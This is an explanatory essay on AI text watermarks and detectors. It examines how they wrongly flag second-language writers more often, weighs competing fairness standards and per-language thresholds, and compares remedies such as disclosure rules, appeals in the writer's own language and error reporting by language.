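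When there are too few second-language essays, Xie and colleagues combine both groups and give more weight to scores typical of second-language essays. Suppose four of 100 past essays have a watermark at least as strong as the new one. Without weights, and counting the new essay, u is 5/101, just under 5%, so the teacher flags the essay. But suppose watermarks this strong are three times as common among second-language writers as in the whole collection. Those four essays and the new one then count three times each, and the other 96 count slightly less than once. The weighted u is about 15%, so the essay passes.

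Five essays are too few to show how second-language scores are distributed, so the researchers shifted the distribution of the whole collection towards stronger watermarks. They tried two sizes of shift, one based on the difference between the averages and the other on the difference among the strongest marks.

The table shows the percentage of second-language essays that the method wrongly flagged when the rule allowed only grammar correction. The comparison set contained 385 native essays and five second-language ones, and the target was 5%.

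| Model and watermark | No weighting | Weighted by strongest marks | Weighted by averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Gumbel sampling | 12.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, green list | 8.8 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gumbel sampling | 11.1 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, green list | 7.6 | 4.9 | 6.3 |

Without weighting, second-language writers who followed the rule faced up to two and a half times the intended risk. Weighting by the strongest marks removed most of the excess in all four cases. The 12.7% is already about half of the 25.5% in the earlier test, probably because the comparison essays were also corrected for grammar. The two figures are not exactly comparable, though, because the 12.7% is an average over eight essay questions and the 25.5% covers only one.

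Weighting also lets more rule-breakers through. With Phi-4-mini and Gumbel sampling, the detector still caught every essay that the model had expanded. For students who went slightly too far by also having awkward sentences fixed, detection fell from 69.5% to 53.6% with the weights that protected second-language writers best. These rates cover only essays that the model had changed substantially. A teacher with 30 second-language essays could use only those essays, which reduced wrongful flags to 3.4%, but the detector then caught only 41% of the mild breaches.

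The teacher's rule also affects how unequal the results are. When it allowed editing for readability, the unweighted method wrongly flagged only 4.9% of second-language essays with Phi-4-mini and Gumbel sampling. This is probably because the model then rewrites many sentences for native speakers too. But a more permissive rule makes serious breaches harder to detect. With Qwen and Gumbel sampling, the detector caught 98.3% of expanded essays when the rule allowed only grammar correction, but 25.9% when it allowed editing for readability.

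Even if the method meets its 5% target for wrongful flags exactly, a course with 200 students who all follow the rule can expect ten. That may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a conversation, but not if it leads to a penalty. Reducing the rate to 0.1% takes at least 999 comparison essays, because with n essays u can never be lower than 1/(n + 1). Few teachers have that many, so a university or group of universities would have to collect them.

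The method also needs a score for each essay, but OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark. The university would have to know which students are writing in a second language, which it may not, and decide whether treating them differently is fair.

### How real editing differs from the simulation

No students used AI in this study. The models edited finished essays in a single pass, while real students go back and forth with a tool as they write, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Several rounds of correction could replace more of a student's words and strengthen the watermark. But a student who types a few of the suggestions into her own document would leave a weaker watermark than one who pastes in the whole corrected text.

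The models are also much smaller than the leading chatbots. A small model may rewrite a sentence even when asked to correct only its grammar, and a better one might change less. The study did not test SynthID-Text, the method used for Claude's and Gemini's watermarks. Watermark strength also differed between the two models, so the comparison essays should come from the model the student used, and the teacher may not know which one that was.

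The TOEFL essays answer eight exam questions, while the native speakers' essays cover 273 topics, so some of the difference in editing may come from the tasks rather than the writers' first language. It is still very plausible that a model corrects more in second-language writing, but the size of the gap could be quite different in a class where everyone answers the same question.

### Whether light proofreading leaves a detectable mark

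Anthropic says that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the corrections "might be too few to register". That can be true despite the 25.5%, because the detector in that test missed about three-quarters of the corrected essays even at a 5% threshold, which is very loose for a watermark.

A stricter threshold would miss many more AI-edited essays. In the 400-token example, the model has to change a third of the tokens before the average z reaches 4. A green-list detector with a 1% false-positive rate would need a z of 2.3, which the model would reach by changing about a fifth of the tokens. Correcting a few misplaced commas in a native speaker's essay would change far fewer than a fifth, but correcting an essay by someone who has been learning English for two years might change about that many or more.

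Anthropic also points out that length matters. Under the same assumptions, the average z reaches 4 if the model changes 17% of the tokens in a 1,600-token essay, or only 7% of the tokens in a 10,000-token thesis chapter. If a doctoral student has a model proofread a whole chapter, the chapter may therefore carry a clear watermark even though the model changed little on any one page.

Anthropic's statement is therefore probably right for most short texts, but it is least reliable for people whose writing needs the most correction. The company has not published figures on how much editing its detector can pick up.

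### Translating one's own work

A doctoral student in Kraków might write an article in Polish and ask Claude for an English version. The argument, data and examples are hers, but Claude wrote all the English text, so the whole article is watermarked even though the law exempts translations.

The meaning of a translation is already fixed, so a model has less freedom to choose words than when it writes an original text, and the watermark may be somewhat weaker. But even if only 65% of the tokens were green instead of 80%, a 400-token translation would have a z-score of 6, and a detector with a threshold strict enough to ignore light proofreading would still flag it.

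The Pulse's *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a note for lawyers, warns that a brief drafted entirely by Claude may carry the same type of signature as one a lawyer wrote and sent to Claude only for grammar, style, translation or proofreading. This is accurate for translation but needs qualifying for grammar, because a lightly corrected brief should score much lower.

If a course allowed students to translate their own drafts with AI, a teacher could use translated essays as the detector's comparison set. Honest students would then be reasonably safe, but the detector would catch few students who had the model compose the essay. Xie and colleagues did not test translation, but they found a similar result when the rule allowed the model to revise transitions throughout the essay. With Qwen and Gumbel sampling, the unweighted method caught only 14.1% of the essays that the model had expanded.

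The best evidence that the Kraków student wrote the article is her Polish draft, which someone who reads Polish would have to compare with the English version. The draft would not be conclusive, because a model could have written the Polish text too. A student who wrote directly in the chat window and then deleted the conversation may have no draft to show.

The watermark tends to remain in the work of the people who needed the most help with English. They are more likely to leave Claude's translation as it is, because they can't tell which sentences they could safely change. A writer with good English can revise the translation until it sounds like her own work, which may remove most of the watermark.

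The same difference can favour people who cheat. In *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, Ardito (2023) imagines two students. Alice writes her own draft and then accepts many of a model's improvements, while Bob has ChatGPT write his essay and changes some words and sentences. Ardito argues that a detector would probably give Alice's essay the higher AI score, although only she did the work. He was writing about classifiers, but the point applies equally to watermarks. Bob also has to reword the essay convincingly, which is easier for a fluent English speaker.

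### How classifiers treat the same writers

Concern about second-language writers began with classifiers, which can flag people who have not used AI at all. In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that several classifiers were more likely to mistake non-native speakers' essays for AI-written text. Many classifiers measure perplexity, which is how hard the wording is for a language model to predict. Ardito explains that people writing in a second language tend to keep to standard phrases, which are easy to predict, so a classifier may label their writing as AI-written. Several classifiers flagged the US Constitution for a similar reason, since it appears so often in training data that models can predict its wording.

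The evidence was disputed from the start. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, objected that the Stanford result rested largely on 91 essays of fewer than 150 words, and reported that its own classifier showed no such bias on longer texts. The Stanford researchers had not tested that classifier, so the two findings did not contradict each other. At the end of 2023, Ardito thought there was not yet enough evidence to say that classifiers were biased in this way.

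A much larger study from August 2026 shows that results depend heavily on the classifier. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 documents that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, a commercial editing service, between 2018 and 2025. They ran 13 publicly available classifiers on each original and on the version corrected by a native-speaking editor. Both versions had the same subject and author, so any change in the score should come from the editing.

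The table shows results for five of them on documents from 2018 to 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period, so the researchers treated every flag as a false positive.

| Classifier | Originals flagged (%) | Edited versions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MAGE | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| Log-rank | 100.0 | 100.0 |

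The same human corrections made MAGE rate the texts as less likely to be AI-written and Fast-DetectGPT rate them as more likely. A second set of figures in the paper shows both changes in the same directions but with somewhat different sizes. The more an editor had changed, the more MAGE's scores fell. However, the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any classifier's scores, so other features of the text must matter much more.

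The highest rates need caution because Park and colleagues converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5, without adjusting the cut-off for each classifier. Log-rank flagged every document, probably because the cut-off was unsuitable for it. The study did not test commercial products such as Turnitin or Pangram. It also used only non-native speakers' writing, so it cannot show whether classifiers flag native speakers less often. It does show that the choice of classifier can decide whether an honest researcher comes under suspicion.

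If a course bans AI completely, a second-language writer who obeys the ban is much safer from a false accusation with a watermark test than with a classifier like RoBERTa. That advantage shrinks if the course allows AI help with grammar.

Watermarks also make it matter whether a person or an AI corrects the text. More than a third of the Wordvice documents were for admissions, such as application essays. An applicant who can't afford a human editor may ask Claude to rewrite her sentences as an editor would, and get a watermarked essay. An admissions office that checked for watermarks would detect Claude's help but not a human editor's.

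Newer classifiers are designed to measure how much AI has changed a text, rather than only whether it was used. *EditLens* (2025) describes one from Pangram that sorts texts into human, AI-written and mixed, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 90.4%. Pangram also used it to study edits by the writing assistant Grammarly. An estimate of the amount of editing would be more useful to a teacher than a flag alone, but it would not by itself prevent wrongful flags. Second-language essays need more correction under the same rule, so even an accurate estimate would be higher for them.

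### What OpenAI warned of in 2024 and what it has done since

OpenAI raised the problem publicly two years before it introduced a text watermark. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it said its research suggested that watermarking could disproportionately affect some groups. It gave the example that a watermark could "stigmatize use of AI as a useful writing tool" for non-native English speakers, but provided no figures.

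Stigma can harm writers even when nobody breaks a rule or faces a hearing, and better procedures for accused students would not prevent that harm. An editor who finds a watermark in a submission may think less of it and choose another, and the author will never learn why.

At the time, OpenAI already had a watermark that it called highly accurate, but it was still considering alternatives. It favoured one of these, signed metadata, partly because a signature cannot produce false positives. But metadata would not have removed the stigma, because the editor would still learn that the author had used AI.

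By 31 July 2026, OpenAI had endorsed the EU's Code of Practice and was working to extend its marking to text, according to its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). In October it announced its watermark, textGrain, as a response to the AI Act, but it had not published evidence that the risk to non-native speakers had gone away.

OpenAI's restrictions on its detector reduce that risk for now, because few teachers and employers can run it and misinterpret the result. Rijo reports that OpenAI justified the restriction by the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. More accurate detection would remove that stated reason, but it would not protect a student whose text carries a real watermark because she used permitted help. OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let outside researchers measure how strongly it marks corrected second-language essays.

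Watermarking ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU creates a further inequality. Few people there speak English as a first language, so most of the English text that ChatGPT marks by default will belong to second-language writers. If a scientific journal gained access to the detector and checked its submissions, it might find the watermark in an article that a researcher in Lyon had polished with ChatGPT, but not in one that a researcher in Chicago had polished the same way. Claude's worldwide watermark would appear in both articles, although it would probably still be stronger in the one that needed more correction.

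## How watermark rules can burden some language communities, and the remedies

A rule about watermarked text can be worded the same for everyone and still burden some language communities more than others. The cause may be differences in how well the detector works, how much people need AI help, whose texts are checked, or how easily people can contest the result. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

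### Four sources of unequal burden

A detector can make more mistakes in one language than in another. In tests by Al Ghanim and colleagues, the Unigram scheme wrongly flagged far more texts in Chinese than in English.

Even a watermark detector that made no mistakes would flag second-language writers' texts more often. These writers have more reason to ask AI for corrections and translations, so more of their texts carry a watermark.

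A detector can flag only the essays that someone tests, so the choice of whom to check matters. A teacher who tests only essays that seem too polished for their writers will mostly test students who write better English than they speak.

Finally, some people are less able to appeal. A second-language writer may have to explain in English, under pressure, exactly what she asked a chatbot to do. Her best evidence may be a draft in her first language that nobody on the panel can read.

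### Two groups under the same rule

Suppose a university allows AI grammar correction and receives 1,000 essays from native speakers and 1,000 from second-language writers, all of whom followed the rule and used a watermarked model to correct their grammar. If the university wrongly flags 5% of the first group and 12.7% of the second, 50 native speakers and 127 second-language writers come under suspicion. If it checks every second-language writer's essay but only half of the native speakers' essays, the number of native speakers flagged falls to 25. The ratio between the groups then doubles from about 2.5 to 5, although the detector is the same.

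Only the 12.7% was measured, in the simulation by Xie and colleagues. The 5% is the rate they aimed for. They didn't measure the rate for native speakers, but it should be close to 5% because the threshold came mostly from native speakers' essays. The decision to check only half of one group is invented.

The table adds two more invented differences, one in how many students use AI and one in how their hearings go. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, but from the third row on, some students use no AI, and the detector never flags those students.

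| Assumption | Native speakers wrongly flagged | Second-language writers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All students use AI correction and the university checks every essay | 50 | 127 |
| The university checks only half of the native speakers' essays | 25 | 127 |
| Only 40% of native speakers and 80% of second-language writers use AI | 10 | about 102 |
| Panels clear 60% of flagged native speakers and 30% of flagged second-language writers | 4 | about 71 |

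In the last row, second-language writers are about 18 times as likely to receive an undeserved penalty. A university that examined only its detector would find a ratio of 2.5 and miss most of the inequality.

### Over-flagged writers and under-protected readers

The same rule can be too harsh on a language community's writers and protect its readers too little. Suppose a university and a news platform use the same detector and act on every text it flags. A Vietnamese student who uses a model to correct her English essay faces a higher risk of being wrongly flagged. Her parents, who read the news in Vietnamese, may get fewer warnings about machine-written articles. In the audit by Nemecek and colleagues, the detector missed SynthID-Text's watermark in 58% of the Vietnamese texts from the chatbot version of Gemma.

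That result comes from one small model, and results for Gemini or Claude may be quite different. But protection is still needed in many languages. Nemecek and colleagues cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which counted more than 3,000 AI-generated news and information sites in 16 languages.

A lower threshold would help the parents but put the student at greater risk. The university and the platform could each choose a threshold if the detector gave them a score. But OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark, so OpenAI chooses the threshold for both.

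### Three standards of fairness

A detector with equal false positive rates across groups is equally likely to flag unwatermarked text from any group. It can still flag all 127 second-language writers in the example, because their essays may contain real watermarks. A school should therefore compare how often the detector wrongly flags students in each group, using essays that students have edited in permitted ways.

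Equal detection rates matter more to readers. Under this standard, a machine-written article is as likely to be caught in Hindi as in English.

The four-fifths rule comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978. It treats a group's success rate as a warning sign of discrimination if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The audit applies this rule to detection rates, so if the best language reaches 95%, any language below 76% counts as underserved.

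The rule's result depends on whether one compares pass rates or flag rates. In the university example, 95% of native speakers and 87.3% of second-language writers pass the check without a flag. The second figure is 92% of the first, so the detector satisfies the rule. But the flag rate for native speakers is only 39% of the rate for second-language writers. The rule also doesn't account for how well the detector works overall, so a detector that finds only 20% of watermarked texts in every language passes easily.

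### One threshold or several

These standards usually conflict, as two invented languages show. In language A, unmarked texts score 0 on average and watermarked texts score 4. In language B, the averages are 0.5 and 3, perhaps because a very common token is green and the model has fewer good alternatives. In both, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Choice of threshold | False positives in A | False positives in B | Detection in A | Detection in B |
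|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 for both | 1% | 3% | 95% | 75% |
| 2.33 for A, 2.83 for B | 1% | 1% | 95% | 57% |
| 2.33 for A, 1.33 for B | 1% | 20% | 95% | 95% |

With a shared threshold, writers of B face more false positives and its readers get less protection. The thresholds in the second row protect writers equally but reduce protection for B's readers. Those in the third row protect readers equally, but the detector flags a fifth of the unmarked texts in B. No choice of threshold makes both the false-positive and detection rates equal across the languages here, because the watermark is weaker in B.

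Similarly, in the audit, separate thresholds for each language hardly changed the average detection rate of the KGW scheme on the chatbot version of Mistral, but they changed the rates for individual languages. Nemecek and colleagues report that detection rose by about 11 percentage points in English and 12 in Portuguese but fell from 38.6% to 13.6% in French. The shared threshold had been too low for French and had wrongly flagged more than the intended 1% of unmarked texts. Raising it protected French writers from false flags but made it harder for French readers to identify watermarked text. Some of the change may be chance, because with 500 texts per language, the five or so highest scores determine a 1% threshold.

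Separate thresholds also treat equal scores differently. An essay that scores 2.5 is flagged in language A but not in language B, where the threshold is 2.83. This is easy to defend between languages, because the same score is weaker evidence in B. It is harder to explain to two classmates who both wrote in English and got the same score why only the native speaker has to attend a hearing.

To set thresholds by language, a platform needs to know only the language of the text, which software can usually identify. Mixed-language posts are harder to classify. In the audit, between 82.5% and 92.0% of texts counted as being in the requested language, depending on how strict the settings were.

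A school that sets thresholds by writers' backgrounds needs information that the essay does not contain. It could ask students, but some will not want to answer, and others will have a reason to claim that English is their second language. Using nationality instead would misclassify a student from Singapore who has always been taught in English. Many people also grow up with two languages and fit neither the native nor the second-language category.

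A school can avoid these questions by giving everyone the threshold that protects second-language writers. If the rule allows only grammar correction and the school is looking for essays that a model largely composed, detection may fall only slightly, as the simulation with Phi-4-mini and Gumbel sampling showed. Detection fell more when the rule let the model repair an essay's logic. Under that rule, Xie and colleagues reduced wrongful flags from 8.0% to 4.4%, but detection of expanded essays fell from 99.1% to 80.5%.

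### Reporting errors by language and group

In *Who Gets Flagged?*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) argue that providers should have to report errors by language and population group before they deploy a watermark. Of the seven major benchmarks they reviewed for watermarks in text, images, video and audio, only AudioMarkBench reports results by language and group. In its tests, which cover 25 languages, false positive rates were higher for female speech than for male speech after certain alterations to the recordings. The three text benchmarks use only English.

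For text, the proposed reports cover false positives and missed detections in each language, and results by writers' language background. Nemecek and colleagues would make these reports a condition of deployment and include equal detection in the assessments that high-risk AI systems already undergo. They don't choose a single standard of fairness because the right one depends on the use and the country, but applying any standard requires measurements for each group.

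*Who Gets Flagged?* also claims that the EU's AI Act requires bias evaluation of general-purpose and high-risk AI but exempts watermarks from equivalent scrutiny. Its only citation for the exemption is an earlier paper that shares two of its authors. "Exempts" is too strong, because Article 50(2) of the Act and the European Commission's later Code both set reliability requirements for marking and detection.

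The claim is right, however, that neither the law nor the Code explicitly requires error rates by language or by group of writers, the results that would reveal unequal treatment.

EU law already requires figures by language in a related field, content moderation. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, with accuracy figures for each official EU language. An implementing regulation specifies accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content. Precision is the share of removed posts that the platform was right to remove, so low precision in Maltese would suggest that Maltese writers lose too many legitimate posts. Recall is the share of posts it should have removed that it did remove, so low recall would suggest that Maltese readers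 get too little protection.

These reporting rules would seem to cover a large platform that used a watermark detector to remove posts automatically, but they would not cover a university that used the same detector on essays.

Cost is a weak objection to reporting test results for each language, at least for large companies. Six researchers at one US university produced 198,000 pairs of texts in eleven languages for the audit, using existing public collections of prompts. Smaller providers that build on another company's model could reuse that company's results, since the European Commission's Code already lets them rely on the model provider's tests.

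A shortage of data is a more serious problem. Confirming a false positive rate of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 unmarked texts per language, so the 24 official EU languages would need about 72,000. Separate results for native and second-language writers would double that. Nemecek and colleagues suggest testing a representative sample of languages instead. This would reveal many problems, but it could not show that the untested languages are safe, because the weakest language in the audit changed with the scheme and the model.

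Providers can estimate an average false positive rate from a small collection of texts by scoring each text with many random keys. With 100 Maltese texts and 1,000 keys, a provider would have 100,000 scores. But this average would not show how the provider's own key treats the most common Maltese words. The 100 texts may also be too similar to represent the range of writing in Maltese.

Delay could also do harm if schools turned to classifiers in the meantime. Some classifiers flag a large share of honest second-language writing, so a poorly tested watermark may be the safer tool where AI is banned completely. But schools can also use neither tool. Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI classifier in August 2023, and Xie and colleagues report that universities across the US followed because they had lost confidence in such tools.

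The demand for testing before deployment comes too late for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which already have watermarks. Regulators could still require testing before detectors are used. A provider could keep watermarking text in every language but withhold its detector from disciplinary cases in a given language until it had published error rates for that language. This would protect writers without removing the watermark from texts that fact-checkers may later need to examine.

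### Uneven enforcement by platforms and institutions

Platforms have more capacity to review decisions in some languages than in others. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must report the linguistic expertise of their moderation teams. According to the European Commission, the first reports in a harmonised format came out in February 2026.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares earlier staffing reports from six large platforms with estimates of how much content users post in each language. It finds that the smaller platforms left millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. The Media Leader puts the numbers at 16 million on X (14% of its EU users), 8 million on LinkedIn (16%) and 7 million on Snapchat (7%). Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic also had fewer moderators relative to content than English.

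The data cover summer 2023 to autumn 2024, so staffing may have changed since. The number of moderators also doesn't show how many mistakes a platform makes, because the platform may use machine translation or send difficult posts to outside reviewers. But if nobody on the staff reads Estonian, it is hard to see how a platform could judge whether a flagged Estonian post merely quotes a chatbot.

Appeals matter because platforms often reverse their decisions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*, 30% of 165 million internal appeals over two years led to a reversal. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that out-of-court reviewers examined more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so these rates don't apply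 to all decisions, but they suggest that users who cannot write a clear appeal lose a real chance of a reversal. Neither source breaks its figures down by language.

None of these figures concerns text watermarks. The watermark studies tested texts and simulated students rather than following people through real hearings. The evidence that watermark enforcement will burden some language communities more than others is therefore indirect, although the same staffing gaps could affect enforcement.

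Universities can also enforce similar rules differently. One may test every essay, while another has no access to a detector, and a third tests only when a teacher is suspicious. A student's risk of being flagged then depends partly on where she studies. Universities could record how many essays they test and how many students they clear, with separate figures for second-language writers where students agree to provide that information. Without the number of essays tested, an outsider cannot tell whether a group is flagged more often because of the detector or because teachers test that group more.

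### Comparing the remedies

Most of the remedies that a university or employer can adopt alone are cheap compared with changes to the model.

| Remedy | Who must act | Main cost | What it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each language | Provider, or an institution that receives scores | Hundreds or thousands of texts per language | Unequal error |
| The same checks for everyone | Institution | More tests | Unequal choice of whom to check |
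| Rules based on disclosure | Institution | Clear forms and some staff time | Wrongful flags from permitted AI help |
| No penalty based on a watermark alone | Institution | Staff time for each flag | Undeserved penalties |
| Better tokenizers | Model developer | Training a new model or retraining an old one | Mainly unequal damage to the text |
| Appeals in the person's own language | Institution or platform | Interpreters and translators | Unequal means of appeal |

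Calibration by language should come early because it needs no change to the watermark. But it cannot strengthen a weak watermark or improve the quality of the text, and it does little for second-language writers. A separate threshold for them needs far more essays than most teachers have. Xie and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of regular courses at US colleges have fewer than ten students. Adding a few essays may not help either. When the researchers increased the number of second-language comparison essays from five to 15, the share of rule-abiding writers wrongly flagged rose from 6.4% to 8.4% for the version of their method that had worked best with five.

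Checking both groups equally is fairer but does not necessarily reduce the number of wrongful flags. In the two-group example, checking every essay instead of only half of the native speakers' raises wrongful flags from 152 to 177. Checking a random half of both groups' essays lowers them to about 89 (25 for native speakers and about 64 for second-language writers), but the university would also catch fewer people who broke the rule.

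Under a disclosure-based rule, students state what help they received, and the university compares the watermark with the statement. If a student declared that she translated her essay with Claude, the university would expect a strong watermark. Teachers can make such statements more precise by listing approved prompts, as Xie and colleagues suggest. A student who saves her prompt and the model's answer then has evidence that she followed the rule.

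Disclosure rules are weakened because honest students disclose more than dishonest ones. A student who had Claude write her essay can say that it only corrected the grammar, and a yes-or-no detector result cannot disprove this. Second-language writers may also have more to declare and may worry that teachers will think less of their work. It would be fairer to ask everyone about help from human editors too, since their corrections leave no watermark.

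A ban on penalties based on a watermark alone is probably the most useful protection, because it works even when nobody knows the error rates for a language. Anthropic itself calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive". However, the ban does not make investigations equal. In the example, 127 second-language writers and 50 native speakers who did nothing wrong would still have to explain themselves, which would take 177 hours of staff time at one hour per case. A higher threshold for opening a case would reduce both the staff time and the inequality.

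Better tokenizers would help people whose languages need many more tokens than English, partly by making the model cheaper to use. They may do less for detection. In the audit by Nemecek and colleagues, detection for several schemes depended more on how well the model stayed in the requested language. Watermark designers could more easily make a scheme intervene less often in languages that need many tokens. Neither change would protect a second-language writer whose essay is in English.

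The European Commission's Code already requires signatory providers to monitor and correct well-supported shortcomings that third parties report. A Maltese fact-checking group that found poor detection in Maltese could ask a signatory to act, but it would first need access to the detector and enough watermarked Maltese text to prove the problem.

Holding appeals in a student's own language is expensive for small universities, but they need to do so only when a flag leads to a hearing. The student should be able to explain herself in the language she speaks best, and an independent translator should read her drafts. Otherwise she may use the tool that caused the suspicion, such as Claude, to translate her statement to the panel, and the statement will then contain a watermark too.
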